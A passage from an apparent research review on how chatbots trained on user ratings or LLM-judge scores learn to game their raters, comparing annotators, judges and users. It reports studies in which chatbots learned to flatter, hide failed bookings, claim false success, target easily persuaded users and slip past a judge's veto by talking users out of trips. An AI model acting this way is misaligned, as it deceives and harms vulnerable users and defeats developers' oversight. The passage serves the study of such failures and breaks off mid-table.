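Third-party annotators can usually tell from a log whether a reply did what the user asked, especially if the user's next message shows their reaction. They can also tell a clearly better chatbot from a worse one after reading enough conversations. When all the annotators agree on whether a user was satisfied, they are often right.

Feelings show in a log when they are strong or when the person chooses to show them. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost trained models on outside observers' labels of emotional speech and tested how well they predicted what the speakers themselves reported. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, predictions of how positive or negative the speaker felt scored about 0.3, but 0.6 to 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. Predictions of how agitated or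 calm the speaker felt scored about zero. Milder feelings are easy to miss in writing. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), where participants acted as customers in service chats, one recurring mismatch was that the customer reported annoyance but outside readers marked the message as neutral.

The other large gap in what annotators see is the user's goal. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for someone, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user has a full description of the need, while two human annotators and a separate judge model see only the dialogue, the final answer and other traces of the work. The simulated user's ratings separated successful attempts from failures better than the annotators' or the judge model's did. Its advantage came from having that description, since a program with a fixed need has no feelings to flatter.

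A developer could record most of what an ordinary log lacks.

| Missing from the log | Evidence that it matters | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full goal | The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* | Ask before the conversation |
| How much detail the user wants | 11 of the 33 large gaps that Chu and colleagues examined | Ask before the conversation |
| Waiting time | 2 of the same 33 | Save timestamps |
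| Unspoken annoyance or boredom | Enjoyment readable in some of the people Komatani and colleagues studied and not in others | Ask during or after the conversation |
| The sense of being understood, or of having to adapt | Style ratings in Numaya and colleagues | Ask after the conversation |
| Whether the advice worked | A failed booking that the customer discovers at the airport | Ask days or weeks later |

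If the developer asks users about their goal and preferred level of detail before the conversation begins, the chatbot can't have influenced their answers. An annotator who has those answers can catch much of what the search users complained about, without relying on ratings from someone the chatbot has been persuading. Feelings can't be collected this way because they arise during the conversation, and any report of them comes from someone the conversation has changed.

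## Studies of language models as annotators of conversation logs

People who read logs for a living get tired, change their standards over a shift and differ from one another. An LLM judge mostly avoids these problems. The developer sends the model a prompt containing instructions and a log, and the model returns a score. Scoring a log doesn't change the model, so it scores the next one with the same weights and instructions.

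### A rater without memory

An LLM judge is therefore the clearest example of a rater whose state a chatbot can't change over time. In the notation of the formal analysis, it starts every log in the same state, θ*. A distressing log can't affect the score of the next one, and a claim that appears in fifty logs is no more familiar to the judge in the last than in the first. The judge's standards change only if the developer changes the model or the prompt. A developer can also start a new call for every turn, which is much easier than finding a new person each time. In the worked example of Bob's log, fresh annotators were the only persuadable readers who gave the chatbot no reason to spread conspiracy theories over ten turns.

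A log can still persuade the judge within a single call, as it can a human reader, so giving the whole conversation one score does not remove the incentive to persuade.

The judge also repeats its mistakes in every log, so a trick that works on it once will keep working. Such a trick may not be hard to find. Suppose each misleading approach has an independent 20 percent chance of working on a given judge. If the chatbot happens to try 20 different approaches during training, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. The training algorithm then reinforces that approach in every conversation, so the chatbot can learn the judge's errors in a way that it couldn't learn the scattered errors of a crowd.

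*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) compared how consistently people and language models rate the same responses. GPT-5 wrote a response to each of 90 scenarios in which an assistant handles private information, such as replying to an email with access to earlier messages. Ninety-four people and five language models then answered the same questions about how helpful the responses were and how well they protected privacy. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.88 for repeated runs of the same model and 0.78 across the five models, but only 0.36 for people who rated the same response. Rerunning one model therefore removes very little error, and averaging the scores of several of these models can reduce only the errors they don't share.

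Despite their agreement, the judges were only partly right about what people thought. The correlation between each model's average scores and people's ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. People's disagreement with each other doesn't explain correlations this low. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five people with an alpha of 0.36 has a reliability of about 0.74, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.86. Some judges overlooked credit card details, or treated clients' first names as harmless when participants did not.

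The participants in this study were also outsiders, because they read about somebody else's emails and imagined using the response, but their preferences still varied in ways that a single score can't represent. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), which compared 13 models with 677 people, found the models promising as judges of privacy but similarly warned that capturing a general notion of privacy can differ greatly from representing individual opinions.

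### Judges resemble readers more than users

The result that most favours language models as judges comes from Svikhnushina and Pu's study of emotional chats. GPT-4's scores for individual conversations correlated with the participants' scores at 0.58, while those of human readers correlated at 0.32. The researchers gave GPT-4 instructions from a method they had designed to approximate participants' ratings, which may have helped.

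Consistency probably explains most of GPT-4's lead. By the earlier estimate, the average of an unlimited number of readers would have reached about 0.62. GPT-4 did roughly as well as the average of several dozen readers would have, and it could have done this without noticing anything that a group of readers would miss.

The newer *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) shows the same pattern. Two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. Language model judges agreed with people on 59 percent of these ratings (a kappa of 0.34), while the two people agreed with each other on 47 percent (0.19). This doesn't make the judges better readers than people. If two noisy readers correlate at ρ, each correlates with the noise-free shared opinion at √ρ. If we treat kappa as a correlation, which is only roughly right,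 a judge that reported the shared opinion perfectly would have reached a kappa of about 0.43 with each person.

Recent models agree with human readers about as well as the readers agree with one another. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated satisfaction in 150 transcripts from τ², a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.85, which was used as the ceiling for models. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.85, and GPT-5.5's at 0.83.

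Language model judges do much worse at matching ratings from the users themselves. *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026) studied about 150,000 exchanges with the question-answering assistant of Trendyol, a Turkish shopping site. Customers could press thumbs up or thumbs down, and 77.2 percent of those who responded were satisfied. Four judges agreed with the customers between 64.5 and 75.0 percent of the time, less often than a rule that marked every customer as satisfied would have. Kappa, which is zero for such a rule, ranged from 0.15 for GPT-4o to 0.27 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

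Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, found a similar gap in Chinese conversations about planning meals, gifts, trips and learning a skill. Users rated every reply from 1 to 5 after the conversation. Scores from the best of several ordinary judges had a correlation of only 0.21 with these ratings.

| Study | Whose ratings the judges had to match | Judges | Comparison |
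|---|---|---|---|
| *GAUGE* | Outside readers | Correlation 0.83 and 0.85 | Readers with one another: 0.85 |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Outside readers | Kappa 0.34 | Readers with one another: 0.19 |
| Svikhnushina and Pu | Participants | Correlation 0.58 | Outside readers: 0.32 |
| Türkmen and Keleş | Customers | Kappa 0.15 to 0.27 | Chance: 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Users | Correlation 0.21 | No human readers |

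The participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's data rated four chatbots of very different quality, which makes good and bad conversations easier to tell apart. Trendyol's customers all rated one system, and Wang's users gave an average of 4.23 out of 5, so there was less variation to predict. The judges in the last two rows are also older or smaller than those in *GAUGE*. Stronger judges would probably close some of the gap, but not the part caused by facts missing from the log.

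### What agreement with readers leaves unchecked

Developers often test a judge by comparing it with human annotators, but *GAUGE* shows that annotators can miss whether an agent succeeded. A program checks whether the agent in each τ² conversation did what the customer needed. Of the conversations that human readers rated as satisfactory, 57.5 percent had failed, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample. The readers' satisfaction was therefore no evidence of success, and a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would be no better at detecting failure.

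*PersonaCUABench* shows how testing raters by their agreement with human annotators can favour the worse of two raters. GPT-5.6-terra played both a simulated user, who knew the full need, and, in a fresh session, an outside judge. The judge's prompt also contained the need, but instructed it to score the agent against what the user had said. Two human annotators, who worked from the dialogue and its results, agreed more with the outside judge (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44).

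The simulated user told success from failure better than the outside judge did. On tasks that change a website, such as placing an order, the outside judge had a 0.56 chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The simulated user's chance was 0.62 when the agent reported back and 0.76 after the simulated user saw what had changed on the site. On tasks that gather information, the simulated user's ratings correlated with the checker's score at 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the outside judge's. Real users have the same advantage of knowing the full need, and they eventually learn the outcome.

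Language model judges can also catch problems that users miss. Trendyol's assistant bases its answers on earlier questions and answers about similar products, which the judges could read but the customers could not. When this material had little to do with the question, 61 percent of customers were still satisfied, but the judges approved of only 35 to 53 percent of the answers. Türkmen and Keleş conclude that customers' ratings of such answers aren't reliable.

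The judges were worse at identifying why customers were unhappy. Each judge chose from the same four reasons as the customers.

| Reason for dissatisfaction | Customers | Four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or incomplete | 62.3% | 37.4% to 59.1% |
| Unclear | 15.7% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Misleading or incorrect | 14.2% | 39.2% to 62.0% |
| Irrelevant | 7.8% | 0.4% to 1.8% |

All four judges erred in the same direction on every row, although they came from three companies. A vote among several judges, which Türkmen and Keleş recommend, can't correct an error that all of them share, though it might still help with single verdicts. In the persona study, the two judges agreed on 74 percent of the pairs, and on those pairs they matched people's choices 83 percent of the time, excluding ties. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should look at the log.

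Some gaps between judges and customers in the Trendyol data arose because the judges applied the company's standard, not because they made mistakes. Customers sometimes typed requests for the seller, such as asking for a particular colour, which the assistant could not fulfil. The researchers had instructed the judges to reward the assistant for declining. Two of the judges approved of about 88 percent of the replies to such requests, while customers approved of 74 percent.

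LLM judges' scores seem to differ most from participants' scores on how a conversation felt. In Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, 12 people described something from their own lives, and language models turned it into interactive stories lasting about 20 minutes. The participants and three LLM judges then gave scores on the same 11 criteria. Both groups agreed on which two models were best, but the participants gave higher scores on whether they would use the system again, how satisfied they were, and how good and helpful the experience was. The differences on relevance and coherence were smaller.

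Huang and colleagues suggest that a plot twist means more to someone who helped create it. That is plausible, but people who have just spent 20 minutes shaping a story may also overrate it. The study has no third measure that could separate the two explanations. It is also small, with 12 participants and 80 ratings.

### Length, style and confident wording

Some of the errors that judges share come from how a reply is written. Trendyol's customers liked long answers much less than short ones, but length affected the judges' ratings less.

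| Rater | Satisfied with short answers | Satisfied with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 80.3% | 66.6% |
| o4-mini | 78.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.7% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 65.9% |

Longer answers may go with harder questions, but the judges and the customers rated the same answers. Training a chatbot on any of these judges' ratings would encourage brevity less than training it on the customers' ratings. Customers most often complained that an answer was incomplete, so they evidently didn't equate length with completeness.

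Judges also call fewer ties than people do. In the persona study, people rated two dialogues about equally good 22 percent of the time, while one judge called a tie in 0.6 percent of pairs and the other in 7.4 percent. If a judge settles such cases by some feature of style, a model trained on its choices learns a preference that people don't have. As an extreme, invented example, suppose that people are indifferent in 22 percent of pairs, that the judge always picks the warmer reply in those, and that the other pairs split evenly. The warmer reply then wins 61 percent of the time, and a reward model fitted to these choices scores it about 0.45 points higher. People's own choices, with ties broken at random, would have given it no advantage. Wang and colleagues also cite 2025 research that found position bias, meaning that a judge's choice between two replies can depend on their order.

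Confident wording matters when the judge can't check a claim. *PersonaCUABench* includes 205 failed attempts to change a website, not counting those in which the agent stopped because the user wanted it to. In 75 of them, the agent's final message misreported the outcome. The simulated user rated these 3.47 out of 5 on average and believed the task was done in 55 percent of them. When the message was accurate, the figures were 3.13 and 41 percent. These are associations, since nobody varied the message while keeping everything else the same. After the simulated user saw what had changed on the site, the average ratings fell to 2.63 and 2.31, and both drops were larger than the original 0.34-point gap between inaccurate and accurate messages.

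Strictness varies a great deal between judges but is easier to handle. On the stories of Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of 1.97 out of 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3.22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 3.58. The gaps were roughly constant across the nine models that wrote the stories, so they had little effect on the ranking. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests asking a judge for a score from 0 to 10 and asking it which of two conversations was more successful. Constant strictness affects only the scores. But a developer who uses a lenient judge for one version of a chatbot and a strict one for the next would see scores fall even if the chatbot had not become worse.

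### Giving the judge a memory of the user

Judges know little about the particular user, and giving them background material alone doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader. Four judges had to say whether a user had liked or disliked a given piece of output. They had the same context as the users, including the users' papers and the passages they had highlighted, along with six worked examples, but did no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports a related difficulty: people's stated attitudes to privacy were not always the strongest predictor of what they did.

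Wang and colleagues had a language model judge score replies using the user's own past ratings. For each user, a language model read earlier conversations, along with the user's score for every reply, and summarized how generous the user was, what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5, and any particular requirements the user had. The judge used this summary to score the user's conversations about a different kind of task. The researchers then adjusted the judge's scores to match the spread of the user's earlier scores. They tested the method on 6,474 replies to 90 users.

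| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | Finding dissatisfied replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge, by correlation | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Copying the user's score for the most similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with memory | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of flagged replies that were truly unsatisfying with the share of unsatisfying replies that the judge flagged, and a perfect score is 1. About 16 percent of the replies in the full collection were unsatisfying. At that rate, flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 0.27, so the ordinary judge did worse than flagging everything and the judge with memory did modestly better. A stronger model helped further. On a subset of 20 users, GPT-5.4-mini with memory reached a correlation of 0.42, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained.

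The correlations overstate what memory would add to training because they pool all users, so a method does better just by predicting that one user often gives fives and another rarely does. Copying a user's old scores captured most of the gain. But training compares replies to the same user, whose generosity raises every reply's score equally. Memory would help training only if it helped the judge predict which reply that user would prefer. The improvement in finding replies that dissatisfied users suggests that it sometimes does.

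Memory of a user's other conversations can also mislead the judge. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, the user wanted an anniversary gift, and the judge marked the reply down for ignoring preferences about travel and language learning that it had taken from those conversations.

The more serious problem is that past ratings reflect the user's altered state. A judge that used Bob's record to predict his ratings accurately would bring back the incentives that come with estimated satisfaction, including the incentive to target gameable users, whereas a judge without memory would treat him like anyone else. At a correlation of 0.36 those incentives would be weak, but they would grow as the judge improved. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this, and they present their judge as a way to screen models before user studies, not to replace user feedback.

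It also matters when the developer collects the ratings. A memory built before a user has spent much time with the chatbot can't reflect the chatbot's influence, but it would hold the user to old preferences, as in reward lock-in. A memory that keeps updating records both the user's real changes of mind and those the chatbot caused.

A developer could instead store only the user's requirements, such as a budget or an allergy, and leave out the scores. The chatbot has less influence over those facts than over how pleased a user feels. Wang and colleagues combined requirements and scoring habits in one summary and tested them together, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain without the scores.

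## Training experiments with user ratings and an outside judge

Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, and in some runs an LLM judge removed harmful conversations before training. These experiments come closest to showing what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings and how much of that learning an outside judge can prevent.

### From simulated chats to a new chatbot

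The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, in most runs 160 per environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' opening situations beforehand, about 128,000 in all.
2. A language model playing the user scores each reply from 1 to 10. A conversation's score is the average over its replies.
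3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest drop out. (The models playing the users were very bad at giving only an occasional thumbs up or down when told to, so the researchers ranked the scores instead.)
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the algorithm built for such labels, makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.
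5. The new chatbot starts the next round. Training stops when the users' scores stop rising.

The four settings differed in what the user wanted and in what could go wrong.

| Setting | Replies per chat | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Strongly tempted by something harmful, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | 2 | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To hide the failure |
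| Advice | 2 | Unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | 1 | Has a strong political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice chats. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy chat, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling the pharmacy's medication to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot described this as a temporary loan and praised her for being proactive. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the harmful behavior also carried over between settings, and a chatbot trained only on advice chats lied about bookings.

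In the booking chats, the chatbot hid the failure in three ways. It claimed the booking had gone through, carried on as if the tool had never run, or cast doubt on the trip itself, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

### Harm aimed at a few users

In those runs every simulated user was gameable, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value honest advice. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who gave low ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Each user had a short profile, which described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced, and the others as people who made their own decisions.

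Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The formal analysis predicts this targeting when the rater is the person in the conversation.

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even without a profile that described them as gullible. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers replaced those descriptions with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster. In another run, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. By the end, it gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the others. Stripping personal details from training data would therefore not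 prevent targeting, because the chatbot can identify gameable users from their replies.

### An outside judge with a veto

Anyone who read the pharmacist's conversation could see that it should not serve as a good example, whatever she thought of it. So the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

| Version | What the judge did |
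|---|---|
| Normal | Answered whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, from a generic instruction |
| Constitution | Answered the same question from a written set of principles |
| Five-point | Scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2 |
| Negative training | Judged as in the normal version, but vetoed conversations became thumbs-down examples |

The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the five-point scale with negative training did not combine their benefits.

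In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge identified and removed most of the harmful ones. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that the judge had classified as harmless. By then the judge was vetoing a large share of all conversations, so the few that passed had a lot of influence on the chatbot.

In the booking and advice chats, the judge had trouble recognising the harm at all. It had this trouble with booking even though it could see the failed tool call, and its instructions explained that the user could not and that hiding an error was deception. Its vetoes stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the judge let that through.

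The new behaviour is arguably worse for the developer, because a customer who has decided against the trip never learns that the tool failed, while one with a non-existent ticket will find out and complain.

The tool's error message may have made the steering easier to learn. It told the chatbot not to suggest booking after an error, and discouraging the user is close enough to following that instruction that a judge might have excused it.

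An invented example shows why a veto can have this effect. Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies after a failed booking:

| Reply | User's rating, out of 10 | Judge's harm score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | 3 | 1 |
| Claims success | 9 | 5 |
| Talks the user out of the trip | 6 | 2 |

Training on the user's rating alone favours the false claim. If the judge vetoes every reply it scores above 2, the false claim is ruled out, and the highest-rated remaining reply talks the user out of the trip. Treating vetoed replies as thumbs-down examples doesn't change this, because the honest reply still has the lowest user rating of those that pass. The chatbot is trained to maximise the user's rating, so it is rewarded for finding harmful replies that the judge accepts.

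If the judge's score replaced the user's rating, training would favor honesty whenever the judge caught the steering. If the judge missed the steering entirely and gave it a 1, the steering would only tie with honesty, so training would not favor it. A judge's failure to notice steering is therefore more dangerous when the judge only filters users' ratings than when it supplies them. A judge that liked the steering, however, would be as bad as the user. Williams and colleagues tested only the filter, so their results are weaker evidence about replacing users with outside raters than they might seem.

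The harm measurements also have a weakness, because GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and the source of most of the harm scores in the results. Any harm it tends to miss would have passed the veto and been left out of those scores. In the chats about overeating and overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. An outside judge without information about the user would have let those replies through.

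Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not necessarily help an annotator either. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Safety data and misleading benchmarks

As a second attempted remedy, the researchers left the users' ratings unchanged and, in each round, added examples from two public collections of safety-related preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

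The researchers ran two published sycophancy tests and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the second measures whether it praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Training on ratings the chatbot could game often didn't affect its scores on these tests, and when the researchers mixed in safety data, the chatbot looked less harmful.

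No user in the tests is both tempted to steal medication and dependent on the chatbot for approval, so the tests never trigger the learned behaviour. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. To detect this behaviour, a developer would have to test the chatbot on conversations like those it trained on. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have those conversations.

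### Why annotators should be harder to game

Williams and colleagues expect many of these problems to affect paid annotators and LLM judges as well. They still think annotators are harder to game than users because, as in the formal analysis, the chatbot can't tailor its tricks to a rater it knows nothing about.

They make an exception for annotators who talk to the chatbot themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Those annotators reveal things about themselves, and the chatbot can adapt to them as it would to a user. By this argument, paying raters doesn't prevent this unless they also stay out of the conversation. Nie and colleagues' static annotators at Meta would be protected, but their interactive annotators would not.

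The experiment with identical opening messages supports the exception, because one exchange was often enough to tell the two kinds of user apart. No experiment tested the main claim, since none of the training runs used only outsiders' ratings. The researchers cite Wen and colleagues as evidence that real annotators can also be misled, and they reason that real users should be easier to game than those annotators.

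### How far simulated results carry over

A study with simulated users can't show how common gameable people are. Williams and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because the harm appeared even when such people were rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes at least one real example of the kind of feedback they describe, a log in which a user responded positively after the chatbot gave in to an attempt to get around its safety rules.

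The evidence on how well language models imitate users is mixed. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, had three models of increasing strength play the user. Each chatbot's rate of sycophancy hardly changed (38 to 42 percent for one and 67 to 72 percent for another), but failures on the benchmark's other main measure rose steeply when a stronger model played the user.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they imitated. In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbots' replies in their own conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on those ratings, and two years later 530 of the same people each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using that person's profile.

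| Who ranked the four chatbots | Picked the participant's favourite |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations with the chatbots | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own scores, checked against their own ranking | 68.8% |

Averaged over everyone, GPT-4o's rankings matched people's almost perfectly (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99). Simulated users can therefore show which chatbot is more popular but not who prefers it, and targeting depends on those individual differences. The third row also includes an outside annotator who estimates satisfaction. That annotator did better than chance but much worse than the participants.

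In the same study, people preferred chatbots trained on real participants' ratings, scoring them 4.3 to 5.8 points higher out of 100 than the original model. GPT-5.4, reading the conversations as an outsider, scored the trained chatbots 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Among replies of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the increase in sycophancy would account for about 1.1 points of the rise in ratings. More specific answers would account for about 2.2 points. These are associations, but they suggest that participants rewarded both usefulness and flattery.

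All the models in that study had already gone through Meta's own preference training, so the study shows what participants' ratings add to that training but doesn't compare them with outsiders' ratings. Some sycophancy also comes from other parts of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it at each stage of training for an open model, SmolLM3. On posts in which the writer was at fault, the model validated the writer in 4.7 percent of cases partway through training and in 62.0 percent after it had learned to imitate example conversations. Later preference training lowered this to 52.1 percent. A developer who changes only the raters would leave the example conversations unchanged.

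A more serious limit is that Williams and colleagues used conversations with only one or two replies. They tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They think a better training method would make manipulation more effective over long conversations. Their main results mostly show a chatbot exploiting weaknesses that users already had. The chatbot gained by changing the user only in the advice chats, where users who took the risky step had a good experience and rated later replies higher. The researchers call this unrealistic. A slow change like Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories remains untested.

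Training methods have improved since then. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on conversations with a simulated user that stays fixed during training. It samples several complete conversations for each task and credits the agent's replies according to how well each conversation did compared with the others. The reward comes from the task, not from the user's satisfaction. A similar method with satisfaction ratings and gameable users could now test the prediction about long conversations directly.

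### Ratings collected after the outcome

Developers can also keep the participant as the rater but collect the rating only after the participant knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping version, the customer needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and can learn about three products only by asking the chatbot, which sees all the details. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price at which the customer could have had that feature, divided by the price they paid.

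One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. The other was trained on ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase. In both cases, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings. With Llama 2 7B and one of the training methods, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true result was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on delayed ratings raised the true result to 0.18.

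The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3 8B.

| Chatbot's training | Rating after the chat, out of 5 | Rating after the outcome | True result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Delayed ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally right after their conversations, so a developer could not have told from the ratings which one was misleading customers.

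Delay helps because the chatbot can influence what a customer expects, but not what the product turns out to do. Simulated outcomes have the same advantage if the model producing them isn't given the chatbot's claims. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, the true result was still positive (0.12, compared with 0.18 for a much larger model).

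The paper also proves that a rating becomes more accurate the longer the rater waits. If each step matters γ times as much as the one before, the possible error after N steps shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1). With γ = 0.9, the error can be 90 percent of its maximum when the rating is immediate, 31 percent after ten steps and less than 1 percent after fifty.

The proof assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same. Delaying the rating therefore corrects false beliefs about the outcome but not changed tastes, so Bob would still approve of the conspiracy theories a month later. A delayed rating would also miss the steering in the booking chats, because a customer who stayed at home would learn nothing new. Similarly, shoppers in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

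Outside annotators can also give delayed ratings. A developer could show the annotator the log and a record of what happened next, such as whether the ticket existed or the customer returned the product. Liang and colleagues apply their argument about influenced expectations to separate evaluators as well as users, but their experiments varied when the rating was given but not who gave it.

### The missing comparison

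No published experiment appears to have trained the same chatbot separately on participants' and outsiders' ratings of the same conversations and then compared the resulting harm. Nie and colleagues had both kinds of rating but combined them, and their live tests measured engagement. Their records suggest that a second group of raters is a useful check. The reward model that overrated the failed twelfth version was trained on user traffic. Another, trained on internal traffic, preferred that version only 43.7 percent of the time.

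They also found problems with user feedback that are unrelated to manipulation. People tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot gives its final answer but not when it asks a clarifying question, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers higher than useful questions.

An experiment that settled the matter would start every chatbot from the same model, with the same number of ratings and the same penalty for straying from the starting model. It would need at least five versions:

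| Version | Rater | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Participant | Rates each reply as it arrives |
| B | Participant | Rates after learning the outcome |
| C | Outside annotator | Rates by own judgement from the log |
| D | Outside annotator | Estimates the participant's satisfaction |
| E | Participant, with an outside veto | As in A, with harmful conversations removed |

The researchers would run each version with short and long conversations and repeat the cycle of rating and retraining several times. They would record the participants' beliefs and preferences before and after.

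Neither group of raters could provide the final measure of success, and an LLM judge would be a poor choice too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but when a fix was possible only with the feedback, LLM judges frequently preferred the worse answer. Tasks with a checkable result, like the shopping task, avoid this. The shopping task also limits the ethical problem of exposing real people to a manipulative chatbot, since the worst outcome is a bad purchase with pretend money.

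The experiment would need either many participants or careful recruitment. Suppose one version harms 15 percent of gameable users and another harms 5 percent. Having the standard 80 percent chance of detecting that difference takes about 140 gameable users per version. If they are 2 percent of the population, random recruitment would require about 7,000 people per version, so researchers would do better to screen for gameable users beforehand.

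The formal analysis predicts that version A will harm gameable users more than version C, and that the gap will widen as conversations get longer. It also predicts that version D will do about as badly as version A if its annotators estimate satisfaction well. If C and D had similar results and both did better than A, keeping the rater out of the conversation would matter more than the instructions. If D resembled A, hiring outside annotators would achieve little unless the developer also told them to use their own judgement.

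## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Records from real products can partly substitute for the missing experiment, because several include both users' ratings and an outside judgement of the same product or conversations. The users brought their own problems, and some talked to the chatbot for months. But in most cases nobody controlled which replies users saw or who chose to rate them.

### The GPT-4o update

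On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the second, the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

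Changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid reply still wins by 0.2 points. If a change to memory also adds 0.3 points to the flattering reply's combined score, the candid reply loses by 0.1 points, though it would have won with either change alone. Neither account describes a training run that left out only the thumbs data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy that data caused.

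OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release.

| Check | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
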